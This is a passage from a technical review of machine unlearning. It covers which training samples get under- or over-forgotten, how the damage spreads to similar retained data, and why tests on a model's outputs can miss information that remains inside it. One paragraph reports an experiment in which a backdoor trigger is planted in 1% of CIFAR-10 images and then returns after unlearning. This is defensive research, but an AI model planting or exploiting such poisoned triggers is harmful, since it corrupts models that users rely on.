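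1. The strength of memorisation is the size of the parameter change that removing a sample would cause. They estimate it as ‖H⁻¹g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss on the sample and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the average loss, then simplify this to the size of g.
2. Samples with low confidence in the original model have large gradients, so they count as strongly memorised. Confident samples count as weakly memorised.
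3. The low-confidence samples dominate the average gradient. But the operator has to keep the steps small to protect the retain set, and the average direction suits no single sample exactly, so these samples stay under-unlearned.
4. The confident samples lie in a flat region of the loss. An update driven by other samples pushes them out of it, their loss rises sharply, and the model over-forgets them.

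The weakest assumption is that the final gradient measures memorisation, because the gradient measures how much fitting is left to do, not how much the model gained from training on the sample. The truck seen from underneath has a confidence of 0.99 and therefore a small gradient, so this definition groups it with the ordinary truck. Feldman and Zhang's score, which compares models trained with and without a sample, would separate the two. The argument also drops H, which is safe only if the loss curves about equally in all the relevant directions, but steps 3 and 4 rely on differences in curvature.

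The third step has another gap because the argument leaves out the retrained model's confidence, which determines how far each sample's loss must rise. For a small update, a sample's loss rises in proportion to the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient. Low-confidence samples should therefore lose their fit fastest, and they end up under-unlearned only if their loss also has to rise much further than that of other samples.

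The original model's confidence gives some indication of which samples are affected. *PeriUn* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared original and retrained models on forget sets of 3,000 images. Retraining hardly changed the outputs for images that the original model had classified with high confidence. It changed them more for lower-confidence images, and the images that the retrained model mislabelled tended to come from this group.

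However, the images that the retrained model still labelled correctly were spread evenly across the confidence ranking. The CIFAR-10 models had a test accuracy of 92.3%, so a retrained model should mislabel about 230 of the 3,000 forgotten images. Even if all 230 were in the less confident half, the model would still label 85% of that half correctly. Low confidence is therefore useful for ranking images but a poor guide to what should happen to any one of them.

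### How many steps a sample needs

Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, measure a sample's influence over all of training with a per-instance privacy loss, P. Each training step adds to P an amount that grows with the size of the sample's gradient relative to the random noise in training. P limits how far the distribution of trained models can differ from the distribution without that sample. A truck photographed from underneath may have large gradients for many epochs before the model fits it, so its P can be high even if its final gradient is tiny.

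For training and fine-tuning with added noise, they prove that fine-tuning on the retain set brings the model within a distance δ of retraining after at most about

k = A log[(B·P + C) / (δ − ε)]

steps. A, B and C are constants, and ε is a remaining distance that further fine-tuning cannot remove under this analysis. When P is large, a tenfold increase in P adds about 2.3A steps, whether P rises from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000.

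To test this, Sepahvand and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by P and took five forget sets of 1,000 images, from the lowest values to the highest. They fine-tuned the model without added noise and counted the epochs until it came within 5% of the retrained one. Sets with a higher P took longer, whether forgetting was measured by accuracy, by a membership test or by a test that plants noise in the forgotten images. An operator who fine-tunes for a fixed number of epochs is therefore most likely to under-unlearn high-P samples.

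Computing P requires gradients from many points in training (the experiments used 35 checkpoints), but measures that need less computation correlated strongly with it. One of these was the gradient at the end of training, which gives some practical support to the simplification by Li and colleagues. The experiments used groups of 1,000, so they do not show that P predicts the number of steps for one photograph. The theory works for single samples, but the available bound for groups was about the same for all five sets, even though their forgetting times differed.

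A sample that the model learns quickly can still be slow to forget. Pan, Ying and colleagues, in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, go further and conclude that the easiest samples to fit are often the hardest to delete. They compared how quickly models learned each sample with how many unlearning iterations it took to push the sample's influence below a fixed level. Across 60 runs on images and film reviews, the rank correlations were inconsistent and mostly 0.2 or weaker, which corresponds to at most 4% of the variation in rank.

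Some of their other results suggest the opposite. Samples linked to high curvature were harder to learn (a correlation of −0.42 with learnability) and also harder to forget (0.57 with forgetting cost). Sepahvand and colleagues likewise found that samples with low average confidence during training, which are typically learned slowly, tended to have a high P. The safer conclusion is that learning speed alone barely predicts forgetting cost.

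### Why harm spreads to similar retained samples

Dolgova and Stich find that unlearning damages retained samples, relative to retraining, mainly when their representations resemble those of the forget set. A sample's representation here is the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes for it.

Linear regression shows why. The model predicts x·θ for a sample with features x, where θ is the list of parameters. Let r_f be the prediction error on the deleted sample x_f, and r_q the error on a retained sample x_q. One step of gradient ascent on the deleted sample's squared error, with learning rate η, changes the parameters to

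θ + 2η r_f x_f.

The parameters move only in the direction of x_f. Taking the product with each sample's features gives the new errors:

new r_f = (1 + 2η‖x_f‖²) r_f

new r_q = r_q + 2η (x_q·x_f) r_f.

The error on the deleted sample grows by the same factor at every step, and the retained sample receives a share that depends on its overlap with x_f. After T steps, its error has changed by

[(x_q·x_f) / ‖x_f‖²] · [(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1] · r_f(0),

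where r_f(0) is the deleted sample's error at the start.

Suppose the deleted sample is (1, 0) with a starting error of 0.5, and η is 0.1. Two retained samples, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.98), start with no error and have overlaps of 0.8 and 0.2 with the deleted sample.

| Step | Error on deleted sample | Error on similar retained sample | Error on dissimilar retained sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
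| 1 | 0.600 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.176 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 1.244 | 0.595 | 0.149 |

After five steps, the similar sample has four times the error of the dissimilar one and 16 times the squared error. A sample at right angles to x_f would be unaffected.

The comparison with retraining gives nearly the same result when there are many training samples, because removing one of them hardly changes the least-squares solution. Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected extra squared error relative to retraining is

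(x_q·x_f)² · c · σ²,

plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c is the same for every retained sample.

They also analyse random labelling in logistic regression, where the harm to a retained sample depends on how much of it lies in the directions spanned by the deleted samples. Fine-tuning on the whole retain set can eventually make the model match a retrained one on the retained training samples, but it may still be wrong on new samples near the deleted ones, which an audit of the retain set alone would miss.

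The couch experiment on CIFAR-100 tested several methods besides gradient ascent. The table gives differences from the retrained model in percentage points. Influence unlearning uses second derivatives of the loss to estimate the parameter change that a deletion would cause. Dolgova and Stich propose the local teacher as the remedy.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
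|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −1.3 | −33.1 | +21.2 | −18.6 |
| Influence unlearning | −0.3 | −25.0 | +23.1 | −17.6 |
| Random labelling | −5.3 | −11.4 | +25.8 | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning | −5.8 | −4.5 | +31.6 | +9.0 |
| Local teacher | −0.5 | −2.2 | +5.9 | −6.6 |

Influence unlearning seems to do almost no harm to performance on the retain set as a whole, yet the model mislabels a quarter of the retained couches. Fine-tuning is an exception to the pattern, since it harmed performance on retained couches slightly less than on retained images in general.

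When the researchers grouped images by representation instead of by class, the groups most similar to the forgotten images also lost the most accuracy and confidence, among both retained and test images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, removing the nines harmed performance more on digits with similar representations. The pattern also held for five other CIFAR-100 classes and for a vision transformer trained on house numbers. But these forget sets were fairly uniform. The images in a random forget set are not all similar to one another, so the damage from removing them would probably be more scattered.

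### When a few classes dominate the forget set

One person's data often belong mostly to a few classes. Yu and colleagues imitated this by removing 30% of CIFAR-100 unevenly across classes, with the kth most common class in the forget set contributing in proportion to k^−γ. A higher γ makes the forget set more uneven. A "rare" class is rare only in the forget set, since every class has 500 training images.

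The FaLW paper contradicts itself about rare classes. One sentence says that under-forgetting gets worse for them as γ rises, but the summary of findings reports over-forgetting, which the figures support. The table shows forget-set accuracy minus the retrained model's accuracy, in percentage points, for FaLW with and without the balance factor, which makes its weights react more strongly for rare classes.

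| γ | Balance factor | Whole forget set | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | +0.2 | +0.5 | −10.0 | −12.2 |
| 1.5 | Yes | +0.2 | +0.7 | −8.0 | −9.5 |
| 2 | No | +1.1 | +1.2 | −12.6 | −18.8 |
| 2 | Yes | +1.1 | +1.3 | −10.7 | −13.0 |

Negative values mean over-forgetting. At a γ of 1.5, accuracy on the rare classes is about 10 points too low, but the overall gap is only 0.2 points because those classes contribute so few images.

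The retrained model's behaviour probably explains why over-forgetting affects classes that are rare in the forget set rather than common ones. With only 500 images per class, a very uneven forget set must include nearly all the images of the common classes. The retrained model then has almost no examples of those classes, and its accuracy on the forget set falls from 59% when the set is balanced to 4% at a γ of 1.5. An unlearned model can hardly over-forget when the accuracy it should match is close to zero. The retrained model keeps most examples of a rare class and can still recognise many of the deleted images, so an update strong enough for the common classes goes too far for the rare ones.

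If someone deletes 300 cat photographs and three truck photographs, the truck photographs are the ones to check for over-unlearning. The balance factor reduces this error but slightly increases under-unlearning in the common classes.

### Where an auditor should look first

In the forget set, images that the original model fitted with low confidence or learned only after many epochs are the most likely to still influence the model after unlearning. The operator can easily record each image's average confidence during training. Over-forgetting is more likely in ordinary images and in classes with few deleted examples.

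The auditor should start with the retained images most similar to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich find this neighbourhood without a retrained model. They sort the retained images by similarity to the forget set, apply one step of gradient ascent to a copy of the original model, and see which groups lose the most accuracy. For the couches, this identified the 1,000 nearest images, roughly those with a cosine similarity above 0.75. Atypical images in this group need the closest checking because the model is most likely to stop classifying them correctly.

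A narrower search also makes each flag more likely to be correct. In the earlier example, 295 of the 29,500 retained images were harmed, and only one flag in seven was correct. If 200 of the harmed images are among the 1,000 nearest, testing only those 1,000 at the same rates (80% of errors caught, 5% false flags) gives 160 correct flags and 40 false ones, so four flags in five are correct.

This would leave the other 95 harmed images unexamined, so the auditor should also test a random sample of the rest. Random sampling matters most for methods such as fine-tuning, whose damage did not concentrate near the couches.

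### Do sample-specific remedies reduce both errors?

Remedies that only change which samples to unlearn, or how strongly, tend to reduce either under-unlearning or over-unlearning while increasing the other. PeriUn, proposed by Yoo and colleagues, applies an existing unlearning method only to the forget-set images on which the model is least confident. This protects ordinary images from over-unlearning and should also reduce damage to the retain set. But if correct unlearning would lower the model's confidence on an ordinary truck image from 0.9999 to 0.97, skipping that image may leave all of its influence in the model. Measuring accuracy would not detect this, because the model classifies the image correctly at either confidence level.

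On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, PeriUn scored 22 points higher than the best existing method on a measure called Tug-of-War:

ToW = 100 (1 − d_forget)(1 − d_retain)(1 − d_test),

where each d is the difference in accuracy from the retrained model. Differences of 5, 1 and 2 percentage points give a score of 92. PeriUn also brought the results of a membership test 8.7 points closer to retraining. These are large improvements, but the two errors can cancel out within d_forget, so the score can't show that both fell.

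Li and colleagues instead give different samples different targets. For a confident image, the target is a mixture of the original prediction and equal probabilities for all classes. For a low-confidence image, it is the typical prediction for the most similar other class. After they removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the forget set was 82.3%, close to the retrained model's 81.2%. Using one kind of target for every image left forget-set accuracy at 95.6% or 98.8%, so choosing the target by confidence helped on average.

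U-LiRA still had an AUC of about 75% against this method, the lowest among the approximate methods tested but far above guessing. This may be partly because the method's target for low-confidence images pushes all of them towards a wrong label, although Yoo and colleagues found that retrained models still label many such images correctly.

Dolgova and Stich's couch results for their local teacher are the clearest evidence that under-unlearning and over-unlearning can be reduced together. The local teacher is a small network trained on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the forget set. Its predictions on the deleted images are used as targets, which gives each deleted image its own estimate of the retrained model's response. The process took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

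The result depends heavily on the quality of those estimates. The retrained model labelled 47% of the deleted couches correctly, and the model unlearned with the local teacher labelled 53% correctly. That figure fell to 20% when the researchers trained the teacher on random retained images instead, and to 16% when they used the least similar images. The poor teachers thus replaced mild under-unlearning with severe over-unlearning. A check of the retain set would not have detected this, because accuracy on the retained couches stayed between 96% and 98% with all three teachers.

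## What can a test on a model's outputs miss?

IAM, U-LiRA and KLoM all measure forgetting from a model's outputs. A low score is evidence of forgetting, but *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score computed from outputs alone can show that a network has lost what it learned from the deleted data.

### Two models with the same outputs

The proof constructs a model that passes every output test and still contains everything the original model knew. A classifier's hidden layers turn an image x into a list of features, h(x), and its last layer multiplies the features by weights V and adds constants b. Let g be a correctly retrained model and f the original one. The construction has two steps:

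1. Compute the features of both models for each image and join them into one long list, [h_g(x); h_f(x)].
2. Keep g's weights for the first part of the list and give every feature in the second part a weight of zero.

The output is V_g h_g(x) + 0 · h_f(x) + b_g, which equals g's output for every image. Accuracy, the results of membership attacks on the outputs, and the distance from a retrained model's outputs are therefore the same for this model as for g. But the hidden layer contains all of f's features, so a linear probe (a linear model trained on hidden features) can recover anything from it that it could recover from f.

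The proof assumes that the network can be enlarged in this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a linear model on d known features cannot hold information that its outputs don't reveal, since its outputs on d independent inputs determine all its weights. The proof also shows only that such an enlarged model exists, and an unlearning method need not produce one. But a cruder version is easy to produce by deleting the output for "cat", which brings accuracy on cats to zero without changing any hidden layer. The resulting model passes an accuracy test, but KLoM might detect the problem, because the model's probabilities for the other classes need not match a retrained model's.

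Whether the enlarged model is under-unlearned depends on the definition. The membership score describes the model's response to a sample, so it would be 0. Under Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, which compares distributions of whole models, unlearning has failed. The difference matters much more if outsiders can download or fine-tune the model than if they can only query it.

### What Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer instead

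Their first proposal is to use models for which the operator can prove that a deletion is exact. People design the features before seeing any data, and only the last layer depends on the training set. With a single feature φ and label y, its weight is

w = Σφy / (Σφ² + λ),

where λ is a constant that keeps the weight small. Suppose three samples have features 1, 2 and 3 and labels 1, 2 and 2, and λ is 1. Then w = 11/15, or 0.73. To delete the third sample, the operator subtracts 6 from the upper sum and 9 from the lower one. The result, 5/6, is exactly the weight that retraining on the other two would give.

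This is Cao and Yang's method of correcting sums. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend it to the choice of λ and to self-training, in which the model labels extra images itself. A deletion can change such a choice only if the two best options were close, so the operator rechecks only the close choices. All 2,400 deletions they tested matched retraining, apart from rounding error. But the model with hand-designed features was only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10. Features from a large pretrained network raised this to 98%, but the guarantee then does not cover that network's training data. Exact deletion also does not hide who asked for it. An attacker with the models from before and after a deletion could pick out the deleted records with an AUC of 89% to 98%.

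For ordinary networks, they propose comparing each hidden layer with the same layer in several retrained models:

ProbeGap = | probe score of unlearned model − average probe score of retrained models |.

Even a model that never saw a 3 has features that help to recognise one, so an unlearned model's probe scores should match those of models retrained without 3s rather than fall to zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed the digit 3 from a small network with 14 methods, and almost all brought accuracy on 3s down to 0.6% or less. The gradient-based methods still left the digit easier to relearn than in retrained models, while methods that remove directions from the feature space erased more than retraining would. No approximate method was within the retrained models' range on every probe.

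A small ProbeGap doesn't prove that the model has forgotten either, because it covers only the chosen probes and layers. After one edit, a linear probe explained 1.4% of the variance between forgotten and retained images at the edited layer, but 46% one layer later.

A second experiment shows how easily hidden information can return. The researchers planted a trigger in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, so that the model gave the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appeared. Editing one layer, with only a tenth of the poisoned images known, cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. After an edit to the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored the rate to at least 76%, compared with 1–2% for a model that had never learned the trigger. This is not under-unlearning by the standard of retraining, because retraining without the known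 poisoned images also left the attack working at least 76% of the time. The remaining poisoned images still trained the model to respond to the trigger.

### Differences inside unlearned networks

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, looked for hidden differences in networks produced by seven existing unlearning methods. They removed a class from CIFAR-10 and compared each result with ten retrained models, using the features just before the last layer. Their main measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

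CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where X and Y contain the two models' features for the same images. XXᵀ lists how similar each pair of images looks to the first model, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match. POUR-P in the table is a method designed to change the features themselves.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Membership test | CKA, forgotten images | CKA, retained images |
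|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 81.1% | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| A further retrained model | 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 40.2% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 10.8% | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Pairs of retrained models had a CKA between 0.78 and 0.84 on the forgotten images, and all seven unlearning methods scored below that range. The model produced by SSD was hardly closer to the retrained models than the original model was.

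Output tests fail less completely than the paper's title suggests. Yong and colleagues treat a lower membership result as better, but the retrained model's result was 26.3%, far from both SSD's 4.9% and SCRUB's 40.2%. Comparing these models' outputs with a retrained model's would have revealed the mismatch without examining the models' internals.

A low CKA also does not show that information about the forgotten class remains, since unlearning can change features in other ways. Yong and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on five forgotten images and counted the epochs until they recognised 90% of the class's test images. Seven of the ten retrained models reached this level, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD needed 25 to 35 epochs, and its accuracy on the other classes was still about 80%, which suggests that some knowledge of the class had survived. SCRUB needed only four or five, but its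 accuracy on the other classes was then 0%, so it may have been giving every image the forgotten label.

CKA describes a whole set of images, whereas *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) scores each record by the cosine similarity between its features in the unlearned and retrained models. It then subtracts the median score for retained records from the mean score for forgotten ones, so a negative difference means that the forgotten records match the retrained model less well than the retained records do. The paper tests four unlearning methods on ten tabular datasets, removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. Membership tests were right about half the time on average, as they should be after forgetting, but the difference was negative in all 12 combinations of method and removal percentage, and statistically significant in 10.

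This evidence is weak because the differences were between 0.001 and 0.005, and subtracting a median from a mean distorts them. The retained records' mean was below their median by a similar amount. When Cosma and Finke used means for both groups, five of the 12 results changed sign and only three were significant. Training in small batches, as is usual for neural networks, also reversed the sign for three of the four methods.

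Cosma and Finke's second measure, M₄, needs no retrained model. For a forgotten record, the tester finds the most similar retained record, then computes the share of retained records whose nearest neighbour is at least as far away. They interpret values above 0.5 as remaining memorisation and values below 0.5 as a sign that unlearning pushed the record too far away. In a network trained to classify faces by gender, M₄ was 0.94 for people whose photographs made up 1% of the data. Across three sizes of forget set, it was still between 0.70 and 0.91 after gradient ascent or fine-tuning.

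However, 0.5 may be the wrong target. On the tabular data, retrained models deviated from it about as much as unlearned ones did, so the face results also need to be compared with those of retrained models. M₄ was also close to 0.5 for CIFAR-100 models before any unlearning, even though membership tests can detect much of such a model's training data from its outputs. So a test that looks inside a model is not always more sensitive than one that uses only its outputs.

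### Slightly altered copies

A model may respond correctly to a forgotten photograph but still recognise slightly altered copies of it too well. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge and measure it as

r = Pr[unlearned model labels a copy correctly] / Pr[retrained model labels a copy correctly].

They add random noise to the photograph, typically making 100 copies, and count how many each model labels correctly. If the unlearned model gets 60 right and the retrained model gets 40, r is 60/40, or 1.5. After removing half of one CIFAR-10 class, they found residual knowledge for more than 7% of the forgotten images, using noise too small for a person to notice. Fine-tuning on the retain set left r nearly as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent and SSD gave an r below 1 even without noise, which indicates over-forgetting.

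Two retrained models also disagree on some copies, so r should be compared with its value for a pair of retrained models. Averaging r over images can give a value above 1 even when neither model has residual knowledge. For example, if one retrained model correctly labels 60 copies of the first image and 40 of the second, and another does the reverse, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08.

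Hsu and colleagues also prove that disagreement on altered copies is inevitable, even for certified methods, but the result is weaker than it sounds. The proof assumes that the unlearned and retrained models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. It guarantees disagreement only with a probability of at most about 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), where ε and δ are the limits in the method's certificate. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about three in 100,000.

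Their remedy raises the loss on altered copies of the forgotten images during unlearning. This reduced r, but the model then mislabelled 14.6% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9.5% for a retrained model, so it over-forgot them. Residual knowledge is also visible in a model's outputs, and a tester misses it only if they check the original images alone.

### Near-duplicates in the retain set

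People often take several photographs of the same scene, and a deletion request may cover only one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, added near-duplicates (altered versions) of chosen images to three image datasets, then removed the chosen images and retrained from scratch. They then used an attack that reconstructs training images from a model. The reconstructions still resembled the deleted images when the near-duplicates stayed in the retain set, but not when there were no near-duplicates. Similarly, after unlearning, language models' answers to almost all the deleted questions were closer to the original text when 50 paraphrases of each deleted question and answer remained in the training data than when there were none.

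Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining can fail to unlearn a sample, because the definition of unlearning requires removing the sample's influence and not just the sample. But the attack may simply be reconstructing the near-duplicate, which is still legitimately in the training data. Whether this is under-unlearning depends on the definition:

| Definition of correct forgetting | Under-unlearning? |
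|---|---|
| The model responds as the retrained model would | No, because the retrained model also learned from the near-duplicate |
| The response rests on generalisation alone (true membership score of 0) | No, if generalising from the near-duplicate counts |
| No information that the sample supplied remains | Yes |
| The model matches one trained without any example of the concept | Yes, if the near-duplicate shows the same concept |

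For an ordinary deletion request, the first answer is the most sensible. Under the third definition, an operator would have to remove a stranger's photograph because it resembles the deleted one, which would be over-unlearning. Xu and colleagues' remedy for images has the same problem, because it also deletes the most similar retained images. If the near-duplicates belong to the person who made the request, it is better to find them before unlearning and add them to the forget set.

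An estimated score can be high even when the true score is 0. The unusual photograph from the worked example has a confidence of 0.60 in the shadow model and 0.99 in the original. If a near-duplicate in the retain set keeps the retrained model's confidence at 0.98, IAM gives the photograph a score of 0.83 and flags it. The shadow model was not trained on the near-duplicate, so IAM wrongly counts what the retrained model learned from the near-duplicate as remaining fit.

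### How fixed is the standard?

Retrained models also differ from one another. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, retraining moved the average features of retained images in directions that had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 to 0.65 between pairs of retrained models. A tester therefore needs a range of retrained models for comparison. Even then, one of Yong and colleagues' six measures gave an inconclusive result for a correctly retrained model. Checking the parameters instead would not settle the matter, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who cite *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, by Thudi, Jia and colleagues.

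Radić, Singhal and Sanyal prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that an approximate method given only the trained model and the forget set cannot always come close to retraining. For example, a model that stores only the median of its data would store 5 for both {0, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 10}. After the 5 is deleted, retraining would give 3 for the first dataset and 7 for the second, but a method given only the model and the deleted number cannot determine which is correct.

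Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study models trained in stages, as most language models are. They prove a result for gradient ascent in linear regression with more parameters than data. Two models that trained on the same datasets in opposite orders start with a parameter difference Δ₀, and after t steps on the forget set it is

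Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where I is the identity matrix, X holds the features of the k forgotten samples and η is the learning rate. If the models differ by 0.1 in a direction that each step stretches by a factor of 1.2, they differ by 0.62 after ten steps. Eventually at least one of them must be far from any single retrained model.

The conclusion would still hold after enough steps if each model were compared with a model retrained in its own order, because the difference between the two retrained models is fixed while the difference between the two unlearned models keeps growing. But operators usually stop much earlier. Yu, He and colleagues therefore also tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, trained on four datasets, with the dataset to be forgotten placed first, second, third or last. After one pass of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama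 model, the log-probability of the unwanted answers had fallen by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. The change in accuracy on a mathematics test also varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order of training.

*On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* reports that the order in which samples are unlearned also affects the trade-off between forgetting and retention on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. These results apply to methods that use only the forget set, not to those that also train on retained data. They do not rule out measuring how far a model is from a retrained one.

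### What output tests can still do

Output tests are easy to repeat and need no access to a model's parameters. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, argue that testing without such access is essential because outsiders can reach many deployed models only through queries. They accept that passing every test does not prove that no influence remains, but choosing better inputs can reveal more. In one experiment, they retrained a heart-disease model without information on smoking, and two standard measures suggested that smoking no longer had any influence. But when they changed smoking in a simulated patient and let blood pressure and body mass index change with it, the predictions changed too. That experiment removed a feature instead of training samples, but the choice of inputs also matters when testing with altered photographs.

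An output test can also refute a claim of forgetting. If a hundred retrained models all give a photograph a confidence below 0.8 and the unlearned model gives it 0.99, the unlearned model is not behaving like a retrained one, whatever its hidden layers contain. The reference models must have trained on the same near-duplicates of the photograph, and the tester must allow for false flags, as the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues does for claims about a whole method.

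Hidden traces may matter little if outsiders see only the outputs. Cosma and Finke found no risk an attacker could exploit in that case. They see a greater risk when a service exposes a model's features, for example for search or to train other models.

### Do the same limits apply to over-unlearning?

The proof about hidden features matters less for over-unlearning, which concerns the model's behaviour on a retained sample. If the output on that sample has not changed, unlearning has not suppressed the model's response to it. Hidden damage could still affect someone who adapts the model to another task. SCRUB, for instance, kept 99% accuracy on the retained images, but its CKA on them was 0.82, whereas it was at least 0.91 between retrained models.

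Over-unlearning, like under-unlearning, may show up only on altered copies of a sample. A model might label a retained photograph correctly but mislabel a slightly noisier copy that it recognised before unlearning. A tester could detect this by applying Hsu and colleagues' ratio to retained photographs and looking for values well below 1. Variation among retrained models also makes both errors harder to detect, since a small drop in confidence on a retained photograph may be no larger than the difference between two training runs.

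Mistakenly flagging a deleted sample as under-unlearned can lead to over-unlearning if the retained data contains a near-duplicate. If the operator in the example above keeps unlearning the deleted photograph until IAM no longer flags it, the model will probably become less confident on the retained near-duplicate too, because its features are almost the same.
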